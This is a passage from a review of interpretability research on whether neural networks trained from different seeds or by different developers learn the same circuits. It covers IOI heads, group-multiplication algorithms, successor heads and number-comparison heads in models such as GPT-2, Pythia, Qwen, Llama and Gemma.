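At a threshold of 90%, all five seeds need two heads. At 95%, seeds 21, 81 and 777 still need two, while seeds 49 and 343 need three. He et al. emphasise this difference in circuit size between equally accurate models, but it appears only at the higher threshold. The success rates of the best pairs of heads vary continuously, and 95% happens to fall in the middle of them.

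A single run can cross such a threshold during training. In the run with seed 21, the best pair of heads succeeded 95.8% of the time after 200,000 steps, 93.7% to 94.4% at the next three checkpoints, and 96.3% at the end. At the 95% threshold, the circuit therefore grew from two heads to three and then shrank back to two. Accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2% throughout.

The same problem affects comparisons between model sizes. Tigges and colleagues reported that larger Pythia models need more nodes to reach 80% of full performance. That number can change because the circuit changed, or only because one score moved slightly past the cut-off. Reporting the success rate at each circuit size, as He and colleagues also do, avoids this problem.

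### What a finite experiment can certify

He et al. mainly sought to determine which claims about a network's internal workings an experiment can establish, and how many interventions it needs. A claim is certifiable if the experiment could, with enough trials, distinguish the network from every network for which the claim is false. If the experiment can't do this, collecting more data from it won't establish the claim.

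Tests of behaviour alone can fail this condition. A recurrent network and a feed-forward chain constructed by He and colleagues give the same outputs with the same probabilities for every input, but are organised differently inside. Input-output tests cannot tell the two apart, however many are run, but recording a single internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Likewise, the nearly perfect accuracy of all six GPT-2 models is no evidence that they share a circuit.

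For a claim that a set of heads succeeds more often than a threshold τ, the information per trial depends on the set's true success rate μ:

D = μ ln(μ/τ) + (1 − μ) ln((1 − μ)/(1 − τ))

Certifying the claim with error probability α takes at least ln(1/α)/D interventions on average. At a 5% error probability and a 90% threshold, that minimum is about 70 for seed 81, whose best pair succeeds 97.5% of the time, and about 19,000 for OpenAI's model, whose best three heads succeed 90.5% of the time. The practical test that He and colleagues developed needed a median of 391 interventions for seed 81 and 93,916 for OpenAI's model. Close to the threshold, halving the gap between the success rate μ and the threshold τ means that certifying the claim takes about four times as many interventions.

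A researcher can show that some set of three heads suffices by finding one example, but showing that no smaller set suffices requires ruling out every head on its own and every pair.

Researchers usually evaluate many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and check whether the best score passes the threshold, which is less reliable. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this procedure accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000, because the best-scoring candidate tends to be one that happened to score well on that batch. Tigges and colleagues used only 70 IOI examples, so the sizes of their Pythia circuits could contain such errors.

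He and colleagues then applied the method to seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, and certified 220 of 223 claims. Three of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and were tested on naming a country's capital. At the 90% threshold, the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters need exactly three heads, while the one with 1.5 billion needs exactly two, so the number of heads does not steadily rise or fall with size. The difference of one head could be chance, because there is only one run per size and seeds of GPT-2 small differ by at least as much at the 95% threshold.

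Certification applies to one trained model at a time, so running more interventions on that model cannot replace training more models. All five Stanford seeds have a pair of heads that passes 90%. But if only 55% of all possible runs had such a pair, all five seeds would still have one 5% of the time. Showing that nearly every run has one would take many more than five runs.

### Repeated runs of Pythia

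Trott found that previous-token heads in small Pythia models formed at nearly the same time in every run but in different layers, which fits the results for GPT-2. Bali and colleagues also found that a head's best match is sometimes one layer away. A researcher looking for a known head in a new run should therefore also search the neighbouring layers.

Trott's result also concerns timing, which comparisons of finished models cannot address. The repeated Pythia runs differ in data order as well as initial weights, so their shared timing does not depend on training on the same text at the same step. This makes it less likely that the different sizes of Pythia develop their head roles at similar times because they were all trained on the data in the same order. The timing could still be similar because they were all trained on the Pile, which contains the same patterns in the same proportions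 in any order.

The *PolyPythias* runs would allow a much more direct test of circuits. According to Bali and colleagues, the project has so far mainly examined how stable the models' performance is and how consistently simple classifiers can read linguistic features from their activations. Neither measurement shows which heads perform a task.

### The level at which seeds agree

Retrained models are most alike in relative depth and general principles. Similar attention patterns appear in the same or neighbouring layers, and the heads that can switch an indirect object identification (IOI) answer are in layers 8 to 10 of every Stanford run. Late MLPs also first promote groups of tokens and then suppress them. Individual components are much less consistent across runs, at least for neurons.

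The evidence is thinnest for roles and connections, the levels that matter for strong universality. Trott and Bali's team identified heads by where they attend, while He and colleagues measured what a set of heads can do together. None of them traced which heads feed into which others in a retrained model. The seed studies therefore support weak universality but leave the strong form mostly untested.

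Researchers could start to fill this gap by computing the scores for the three steps of the IOI circuit in each of the ten existing runs of Pythia-160M. If all ten runs lack duplicate-token heads, as the original does, that would suggest the heads are missing because of the model's size rather than by chance.

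## Small networks that learn group multiplication

Tracing a circuit in a language model takes so much work that nobody has compared complete circuits across many seeds. Researchers also have no list of the circuits that could do a given task. Small networks that learn a mathematical task avoid both problems, because training many of them takes little compute and the mathematics limits the possible solutions. Chughtai and colleagues studied such networks and found evidence for weak universality and against the strong form.

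### Multiplying with matrices

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity) must leave the others unchanged, and every element needs an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to 4 form a group under addition modulo 5, where totals of 5 or more wrap around, so 2 + 4 = 1. The 120 ways of reordering five objects form a group called S₅, in which combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

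The networks receive two group elements, a and b, and have to output their combination, ab. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the networks do this with representations. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for ab, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). Representations that don't split into smaller ones are called irreducible, and every finite group has a limited number of them.

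For one irreducible representation, the algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. Score each possible answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c and the trace is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal.

If c is the right answer, then ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is the identity matrix, and no other matrix in the representation has as large a trace. The right answer therefore always gets the top score, though it ties with any other elements that the representation gives the same matrix. For example, the sign representation of S₅ assigns 1 to half of the reorderings and −1 to the other half, so on its own it only narrows 120 candidates down to 60.

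### An example in addition modulo 5

For addition modulo 5, the matrices are rotations. The representation with frequency k maps x to a rotation by 72 × k × x degrees. Only frequencies 1 and 2 matter, because frequencies 4 and 3 give the same scores as 1 and 2, respectively.

With frequency 1, the numbers 2 and 4 become rotations by 144° and 288°. Together they make 432°, which is the same as 72°, the rotation for 1. With frequency 2, the same numbers become rotations by 288° and 576°. These add up to 864°, which is the same as 144°, the rotation for 1 at this frequency.

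The trace of a rotation by an angle θ is 2 cos θ. Without the constant factor of 2, the scores for 2 + 4 are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1: cos(2π(6 − c)/5) | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Frequency 2: cos(4π(6 − c)/5) | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Sum of both | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A network using either frequency alone answers 1, but the two networks rank the wrong answers differently. The highest-ranked wrong answers are 0 and 2 with frequency 1, and 3 and 4 with frequency 2. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this difference. Using both frequencies increases the right answer's lead from 0.69 to 2.5, which is an advantage of learning more than one.

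### What varied between networks

Chughtai and colleagues trained MLPs with one hidden layer and one-layer transformers on seven groups. They used four seeds for each combination of architecture and group, for a total of 56 networks, and trained another 50 MLPs on S₅. The table shows how many representations each network learned.

| Group | Elements | Representations per MLP | Representations per transformer |
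|---|---|---|---|
| C₁₁₃ (addition modulo 113) | 113 | 10–15 | 3–4 |
| C₁₁₈ (addition modulo 118) | 118 | 11–12 | 3–5 |
| D₅₉ (rotations and reflections of a 59-sided polygon) | 118 | 9–12 | 3–5 |
| D₆₁ (the same for 61 sides) | 122 | 11–15 | 3–9 |
| S₅ (reorderings of five objects) | 120 | 2–4 | 2 |
| S₆ (reorderings of six objects) | 720 | 3–5 | 1–2 |
| A₅ (half of S₅, the even reorderings) | 60 | 3–4 | 1–3 |

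The choice of representations also varied. The four transformers that learned addition modulo 113 used the frequencies 16, 30 and 56; 43, 49, 52 and 53; 19, 25, 33 and 56; and 11, 12 and 18. Only frequency 56 was used by more than one transformer. On S₅, all four transformers learned the sign representation, but two also learned the four-dimensional "standard" representation, while the other two learned a different four-dimensional representation, "standard-sign". The results were much more consistent on S₆, where all four learned the same five-dimensional representation and three also learned the sign representation.

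S₅ has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every element. In the 50 additional runs, the MLPs most often learned the sign and standard representations. They learned the standard-sign representation and the two five-dimensional ones less often, and never learned the six-dimensional one. Most of these networks used two representations, but some used more.

The order in which networks learned representations was only partly consistent. They generally learned lower-dimensional representations first, and on S₅ they consistently learned the one-dimensional sign representation first. But one MLP trained on D₆₁ learned the sign representation eighth, after seven two-dimensional representations.

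The number of representations overstates the variation somewhat. Chughtai and colleagues used a very low threshold, counting any representation whose correlation with the network's logits was above 0.005. Some of the counted frequencies may also be by-products of others. One MLP that learned addition modulo 113 has 11 frequencies, and five of them (14, 41, 44, 48 and 50) are each double one of the other six, if we treat k and 113 − k as the same frequency. The hidden neurons use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. Applying ReLU to a wave also produces a wave at twice the frequency, so the network may not have learned these five independently.

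Chughtai and colleagues found that, by their measures, all the networks used matrix representations but differed in which ones they used, how many, and the order in which these appeared. The researchers therefore concluded that the networks share an algorithm but not specific features and circuits. They still thought that a "periodic table" of features might be possible. For S₅, such a table would list the six representations, and each network would use some of them.

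### Why the choice of frequency is arbitrary

Networks trained on addition modulo a prime were bound to vary in the frequencies they use. In the modulo-5 example, doubling every number turns 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 0, 2, 4, 1 and 3. Every correct sum remains correct, but a network that used frequency 2 on the original numbers uses frequency 1 on the new ones. The network starts with random vectors for the numbers and has no information about their size, so nothing in the task can make it favour one frequency. The same is true for all 56 frequencies modulo 113.

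Strong universality could not have held for this task with any networks, so the results for C₁₁₃ provide little evidence about tasks without this symmetry.

S₅ provides better evidence because no relabelling of its elements turns the standard representation into standard-sign, so training could have consistently favoured one. The MLPs learned standard more often but sometimes learned standard-sign.

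### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks differ in more than their frequencies. They trained transformers to add modulo 59 and found two algorithms, both of which place the numbers around a circle.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers, as in the modulo-5 example. This requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention makes possible. The Pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line. This requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

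The two algorithms give different scores. With w = 2πk/59 for frequency k, they are:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes Pizza unreliable when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. In the modulo-5 example, 2 and 4 are 144° apart at frequency 1, so Pizza would multiply every score by only 0.31. At frequency 2 they are 72° apart and the factor is 0.81. A network can therefore use one frequency to make up for the weakness of another.

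Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in a transformer with constant attention, in which each head gives every position the same weight. When they kept only one circle of its embeddings, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three. A transformer with ordinary attention, which used the Clock algorithm, reached 100% with three circles.

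They then mixed constant and learned attention in different proportions. Networks with mostly constant attention tended to use Pizza, and those with mostly learned attention tended to use Clock. Some networks in between may use Clock for one circle and Pizza for another.

Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention before they switched to Clock. Members of a model family usually differ in width, so at some intermediate shares of learned attention, a change in size alone could change how a network combines its inputs.

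But many of the networks fit neither description neatly. Only 34.31% of the one-layer transformers that reached perfect accuracy had embeddings that met the researchers' standard for a circle. The figure was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of the other networks to future work, so there could be more than two algorithms.

### Cosets instead of matrices

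Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) posed a more direct challenge in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They trained MLPs of the same design on the same task, 128 for S₅ and 100 for S₆, but concluded that these networks don't multiply matrices, except for the one-dimensional sign representation.

One explanation of these networks uses subgroups and cosets. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full one, such as the 24 reorderings of five objects that leave the last object in place. A coset is the set produced by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element of the full group. For example, one coset of this subgroup contains the 24 reorderings that move the last object to the first position.

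In their account, a hidden neuron adds one number that depends on a to another that depends on b. The total is zero exactly when ab belongs to a particular coset. A positive total activates the neuron, which means that ab does not put a certain object in a certain position. ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the network needs another neuron with the opposite signs to cover those cases. There are 25 combinations of object and position, and together they identify every element of S₅.

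Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by examining and altering the networks. More than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most were almost constant on each coset. Removing the remaining neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the information in negative totals. The networks improved, as the account would suggest, with the average loss falling from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

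Stander and colleagues accepted much of the earlier evidence but interpreted it differently. The logits correlate with the traces of representations, but they would also correlate if the network were counting the cosets that ab and c have in common. They could not find the multiplied matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had reported.

Whether two networks have the same circuit also depends on which description is used. Some circuits use the same kind of ten-element subgroup but correspond to different representations in different runs. They count as different circuits when described by their representations, but as the same circuit when described by their cosets.

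### An account that joins the two

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argued that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. The matrix multiplication account did not explain what the ReLU step does. The coset account constrained the weights too little, allowing some that would not solve the task.

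Their own account starts from a set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For the standard representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, u and u′. The score for answer c is a sum over all 25 pairs:

score(c) = −Σ [u · ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹)u′] × ReLU[v · (u − u′)]

Here v is a vector that is constant across the circuit. If c is right, ρ(a⁻¹cb⁻¹) is the identity matrix and leaves u′ unchanged. Pairs with u = u′ then contribute nothing, because the ReLU term is zero. For every other pair, the dot product of u and u′ is negative, so the minus sign at the front makes the contribution positive. If c is wrong, the matrix can move u′ onto a different vector u, which makes their dot product positive and lowers the score.

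Such neurons fit both earlier descriptions, because their weights come from a single representation and are also constant on cosets. The account may also explain why networks learn standard more often than standard-sign, although both have four dimensions. The smallest suitable set has five vectors for standard and ten for standard-sign, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for standard and 100 for standard-sign. Wu and colleagues found that this measure correctly ranked all the S₅ representations by how often networks had learned them.

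The explanation is not completely settled. If the number of neurons determines which representations a network learns, we would expect wider networks to learn standard-sign more often. But Chughtai and colleagues varied the hidden layer from 32 to 256 neurons and saw no noticeable effect.

To test their account, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a network without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. If the account is wrong, the proven minimum can be too low to be useful, but it cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. They applied the program to 100 new S₅ networks. For 45% of them, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% and took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. For about half, it guaranteed nothing. A similar program based only on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network, although the researchers acknowledge that its assumptions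 may have been too pessimistic.

Many of the failures reflected real differences between networks. In 45 of the 100 networks, either v was not constant or some pairs of vectors were missing, so only about half fit the more exact account. But all 100 had neurons that used a single representation and were nearly constant on cosets, the properties that the two earlier teams had described.

Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset study's interventions on a network that they knew could not work as the coset account describes. The effects were in the same direction as in the coset study. An explanation can therefore pass several causal tests and still be wrong about the mechanism, which is also a risk for circuits in language models.

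### One template for modular addition

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock, Pizza and ordinary MLPs all implement one abstract algorithm. The paper compares this algorithm to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder defines a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

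A prime such as 5 or 59 has no factors except 1 and itself, so it has no exact sets of this kind. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate sets, whose numbers are close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the modulo-5 example, the neighbours of 1 are 0 and 2 at frequency 1, and 3 and 4 at frequency 2. The candidate sets are therefore {0, 1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}, and only 1 belongs to both. Each set contains the answers with positive scores at its frequency in the table above.

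To test the idea, the researchers trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, using many settings and both prime and composite moduli. In one-layer networks, a single wave described the input to most neurons well. Replacing the first-layer neurons in deeper networks with such waves usually didn't reduce accuracy. Later transformer layers needed a more complicated formula that also included waves in a + b.

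They also derived how many frequencies a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random from those available modulo n, then with probability at least p, the right answer will lead every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score, provided that

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1]

For a modulus of n = 113, a probability of 90% and a lead of 10%, six frequencies are enough, and for a modulus ten times as large, eight are enough. When McCracken and colleagues varied n, the number of frequencies that networks learned also grew roughly with log n.

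The exception was MLPs with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which learned about n/2 frequencies, nearly all of them. Adding a trainable embedding or another layer sharply reduced the number, and the researchers don't know why.

The formula helps explain why networks trained from different random seeds use different frequencies. If almost any small set of frequencies scores the right answer clearly above the others, networks can use different sets and perform equally well. The abstract algorithm includes random frequencies, so it describes what these networks share but doesn't predict which frequencies a given network will use.

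It is less clear whether the algorithm also covers the networks that Zhong and colleagues left unexplained. Zhong's team classified networks by their embeddings, while McCracken and colleagues mainly examined neurons, so a network without clean circles in its embeddings could still have neurons of the expected kind. McCracken's team also conjectures that networks use approximate cosets for every group. Their evidence comes from their own work on modular addition and from the coset study of permutations, and they did not test other groups.

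### How the level of description changes the verdict

These researchers agree on many of the measurements, so the dispute about universality is partly about what counts as the same algorithm.

| What we compare | Do the networks agree? |
|---|---|
| Combining several sets of candidate answers | Mostly, for modular addition; a conjecture for groups in general |
| Using features that come from irreducible representations | Yes, in all seven groups |
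| Which representations a network uses | Often not, even when only the seed changes |
| How a network combines the two inputs | It depends on attention and width |
| The exact arrangement of neurons for S₅ | In about half of the networks |

The networks' results in the top row of the table, which describes a shared algorithm or general principle on the scale from the first section, support weak universality. The results in the lower rows, which describe something closer to roles and connections, contradict strong universality. Similarly, the IOI circuits of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M share an algorithm but use partly different heads.

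A shared description of several networks is useful only if it rules something out. Any two successful networks look alike if they are described abstractly enough. For example, they all "compute the right answer", but that doesn't explain how they work. The description from McCracken and colleagues does rule things out, because it predicts how the number of frequencies grows with the modulus and what neurons in an unfamiliar network should look like.

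Knowing the algorithm makes a new network easier to analyse. For addition modulo 113, a researcher can check 56 possible frequencies instead of searching for an unknown mechanism. They still have to check each network, because they can't infer its frequencies from those of another.

### How far the results apply to language models

Group multiplication is a better test of universality than most language tasks in one respect, because researchers know exactly which representations exist. They can also run a network on every input and train it from scratch a hundred times. For indirect object identification (IOI), they have prompts built from templates, a few models, and no complete list of possible circuits. If strong universality fails in a setting as simple as group multiplication, we should not assume it for language models without evidence.

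The disagreements about S₅ show that an explanation of a network can pass its tests and still be incomplete. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits, and removing the standard representation's product from the neurons made the network worse than random guessing. Two later teams still found important structure that this analysis had missed. Labels such as "name mover" and "S-inhibition head" have passed similar tests in much larger networks, where researchers cannot check every input, so these labels may also be incomplete.

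On the other hand, the task may exaggerate how much networks vary. Modular addition has many equally good solutions because of its symmetry. Natural language lacks this symmetry, since words differ in frequency and meaning, and this could push separate training runs towards the same features. A language model must also use its components for many tasks. Induction heads help with any repeated text, so a model is likely to develop them whether or not it needs them for IOI. This could leave it less freedom than a network with a single task, as happened when Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on several logic gates.

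But language tasks can have several solutions too, such as the different ways of detecting and suppressing the repeated name in IOI. Models should tend to agree on one solution if it is clearly better, but if several work about equally well, the choice could be as arbitrary as that between standard and standard-sign. The group experiments cannot show which is the case for IOI.

Chughtai and colleagues suggested looking for the IOI circuit in language models that differ only in their seed, to find out how many variants of it exist. This would take many runs, because a single network may not show every variant. Their main S₅ network, for example, used only two of the five representations that appeared across all the seeds.

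## The same tasks in other model families and in much larger models

Two sizes of Pythia share their training data, tokenizer and architecture, and any of these could explain why their circuits match. If a circuit also appears in another developer's models, it cannot depend only on what one family shares. Its absence would be harder to interpret, because two families usually differ in several ways and researchers can seldom tell which difference matters.

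GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M share most head roles for indirect object identification (IOI). Researchers have also compared other families and tasks, mostly in 2026 preprints and workshop papers. Several of these papers have flaws that weaken their conclusions.

### Successor heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2

The clearest agreement between families concerns one type of attention head, the successor head, which can turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". In *Successor Heads* (2023, later published at the peer-reviewed conference ICLR), Gould, Ong and colleagues found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The three families differ in training data, tokenizer and architecture.

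Gould and colleagues tested each head's weights directly:

1. Take a token from one of eight sequences, which include the numerals up to 200, days, months and letters.
2. Pass it through the model's first MLP and then through the head, as if the head attended only to that token.
3. Convert the result into logits and check whether the next item scores higher than every other item in the same sequence.

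The logits are computed as W_U W_OV MLP₀(W_E), where W_E turns tokens into vectors, W_OV is the head's effect on a vector it attends to, and W_U turns vectors into logits. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens. Numerals make up about two thirds of the basic list, so a head could qualify without handling days or months.

More detailed experiments on head 12.0 of Pythia-1.4B suggest that it reads a more general representation. Gould and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the last digit of a numeral from the first MLP's output. The classifier also gave the right position, modulo 10, for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences. The model therefore represents "2", "32", "second" and "February" partly in the same way. The researchers report similar number representations in other models.

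They also split each token's representation into its position in a sequence and the type of sequence. Combining the position of one token with the sequence type of another always produced the right token on held-out pairs. But the successor head did not always output the next item when given these combinations, so the split probably misses something the head uses.

Gould and colleagues interpret their results as evidence for weak universality. The models have heads that play the same role and read at least some of the same features. The test examines each head on its own, so it doesn't show whether the models also use successor heads in the same larger circuits.

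### Twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M

The preprint *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-2 small with Pythia-160M, a model of the same shape from a different family, on 12 tasks, including IOI, greater-than and subject-verb agreement.

For each task, they used 100 examples with five paraphrases each. They computed how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights and looked for directions of change that the examples had in common. A head scored highly if its weights accounted for much of this shared response. They then identified heads that mattered in similar ways for most tasks, which they call universal. Here "universal" means across tasks within one model, which is a different sense from the one in the universality hypothesis.

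To test a set of heads, the researchers projected the residual stream onto the directions associated with that set and measured the "lift", their term for how much the right answer's logit difference rose.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|
| Heads shared by most tasks | Nine, in layers 0 to 2 | Nine, in layers 7 to 10 |
| Lift from the shared heads | 0.86 to 4.51, on all 12 tasks | −0.15 to 0.96, with no clear effect |
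| Lift on greater-than from heads specific to it | 0.32 | 1.01 |
| Lift on IOI from components specific to it | 0.67 | −0.05 |

In Pythia-160M, the shared heads had their largest lift on a gender-bias task, but a random set of 22 components had a larger lift (2.12). Zhang and colleagues point out that this model's gradients are noisier, which makes their method less sensitive, so they do not conclude that the model lacks shared heads.

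Tigges and colleagues had already traced an IOI circuit in Pythia-160M with path patching, yet the components that Zhang and colleagues' method selected for IOI have no effect on the task. Head 9.4 is a name mover in that circuit, but Zhang and colleagues classify it as specific to naming a person's country and find no lift from it on IOI. If their method can miss a known circuit in this model, its failure to find a shared set of heads is weak evidence that no such set exists.

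The greater-than results are easier to reconcile with earlier work. In GPT-2 small, the main heads are 9.1 and 10.7, and projecting onto their directions lowers the IOI logit difference by 0.50. This makes sense because 10.7 is a negative name mover in the IOI circuit. In Pythia-160M, the method finds five heads, including 5.9, which Tigges and colleagues identified as the main successor head for most of training.

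GPT-2 small and Pythia may use different numbers of attention heads but split the computation between heads and MLPs in a similar way. Zhang and colleagues contrast a narrow attention circuit in GPT-2 small with a broader one in Pythia that also uses late MLPs, but Hanna and colleagues had shown that late MLPs do much of the comparison in GPT-2 small too.

The two models are more clearly alike in which tasks resemble one another. In both, the two greater-than tasks form a group, as do the three agreement tasks and the two tasks about countries. Only one of the 12 tasks, naming a person's profession, falls in a different group in each model. This similarity in grouping does not show that matching heads perform the tasks.

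### IOI in three models with a billion active parameters

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a preprint by Xu (2026), reports greater differences between families. It compares Pythia 1B with two models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMo differs from Pythia in training data, tokenizer and architecture. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that replaces each MLP with 64 small networks and uses only eight of them for each token. Xu describes OLMo and OLMoE as trained on similar web data, so comparing these two comes closer to isolating the effect of architecture.

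Xu selected heads by where they attend. Candidate name movers attend from the last token more to the right name than to the wrong one, and candidate S-inhibition heads attend more to the wrong one. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after disabling each group. For two of the groups, the brackets show the average change after disabling the same number of random heads in the same layers.

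| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five candidate name movers | +7 (+3) | −17 (−10) | −18 (−1) |
| Five candidate S-inhibition heads | −33 (−4) | −32 (−7) | +1 (−11) |

Previous-token heads have the largest effect on IOI in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the models implement the task in three different ways. Across IOI and three other tasks, no two of the 12 task-model pairs had both the same most important type of head and a similar effect size.

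This conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. A model can have name movers even if disabling them has little effect. Name movers would seem unimportant by Xu's criterion even in GPT-2 small, where researchers discovered them, because that model has backup heads.

Selecting heads by their attention patterns can also mix name movers with negative name movers. If the Pythia group contains both, disabling the whole group could have little effect or even improve accuracy.

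The results also depend on the measure. Xu's accuracy figure counts an answer as right only if the right name has the highest logit of all tokens. Disabling the S-inhibition candidates in OLMoE hardly changes this accuracy, but it reduces the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia 1B, disabling the name movers and S-inhibition heads together changes the logit difference from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name ends up with the higher logit. S-inhibition candidates therefore matter in all three models by at least one measure, as we would expect if the models shared the known IOI algorithm.

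The previous-token result is harder to reconcile with a single circuit. In the known circuit, previous-token heads support IOI through induction heads, but disabling the induction heads in Pythia 1B lowers its score by only one point. The previous-token heads may contribute to the answer by another route, or disabling them may disrupt how the model processes text in general. Either way, Pythia depends on them much more than the other two models do.

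Xu did not check the method on GPT-2 small, whose circuit is known. In Xu's test, that model scored the right name above the wrong one only 57% of the time, compared with 99.3% in Wang's. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model. Different prompts or scoring may explain part of this gap, but Xu's figure is so low that the test itself may have a problem.

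On the greater-than task, disabling the five selected heads lowers accuracy by 69 points in Pythia 1B, but by only 1 in OLMo and 5 in OLMoE. Disabling random heads has almost no effect in any of the three, so the models clearly differ in how much they rely on the selected heads. This result does not show whether they differ in the comparison itself, which MLPs mostly carry out in GPT-2.

### Induction heads that change roles

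In a second preprint, *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed the same three models through training. Pythia 1B had at least three strong induction heads by 6 billion tokens, OLMo by 23 billion and OLMoE by 20 billion, its first available checkpoint. The checkpoints are too far apart to compare the timing closely, but all three models developed these heads within the first few percent of training.

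The heads that filled this role then changed. The set of induction heads when the role first appeared and the set at the end had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.29 to 0.33. Tigges and colleagues had seen similar turnover in Pythia-160M, and Xu found it in other families.

The two strongest early induction heads in OLMoE later became duplicate-token heads. Disabling one of them at the end of training still reduced accuracy on an induction task by 3.1 points. In the IOI circuit, both kinds of head help detect the repeated name. If heads can switch between these roles during training, it is less surprising that some models use both kinds and others use only one.

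### Comparing two numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared six newer models in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a paper from the student research workshop of the computational linguistics conference ACL. Four are Alibaba's Qwen models, one is Meta's Llama 3 and one Google's Gemma 2. The models answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" with "Yes" or "No", and all six were right at least 98% of the time.

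To find the heads responsible, Bhardia and colleagues swapped the two numbers in the prompt to reverse the answer. They then ran the model on one version of the prompt, but replaced one head's output with its output from the other version. An effect of 0 means the replacement did not change the answer's logit, and 1 means it closed the whole gap in that logit between the two versions.

| Model | Layers | Strongest head | Relative depth | Effect of strongest head | Effect of second head |
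|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 17.1 | 61% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 24.5 | 67% | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 22.5 | 61% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 18.15 | 64% | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 15.4 | 47% | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 25.8 | 60% | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Qwen2.5-3B was examined most closely. The outputs of heads 24.5 and 24.7 clearly separate true comparisons from false ones, while the residual stream just before layer 24 does not appear to. Adding or subtracting the direction that separates true from false often reversed the model's answer. Path patching showed that head 20.12 feeds both heads. Head 24.5 then contributes most to a neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 to one that promotes "No".

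In all four Qwen models, the strongest head writes a similar signal at a similar relative depth. Bhardia and colleagues say that the branching structure is also consistent, but their results show it clearly in only two models. In Qwen3-1.7B, head 15.9 feeds both main heads, much as 20.12 does in Qwen2.5-3B. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest input to the main head comes from layer 0 and has an effect of only 0.04. For Qwen3-4B, Bhardia and colleagues report connections for head 22.6 instead of 22.5, and all are below 0.02.

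The agreement within Qwen is still more informative than agreement between two sizes of Pythia. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are separate generations that Alibaba trained on different data, so they count here as two families from one developer.

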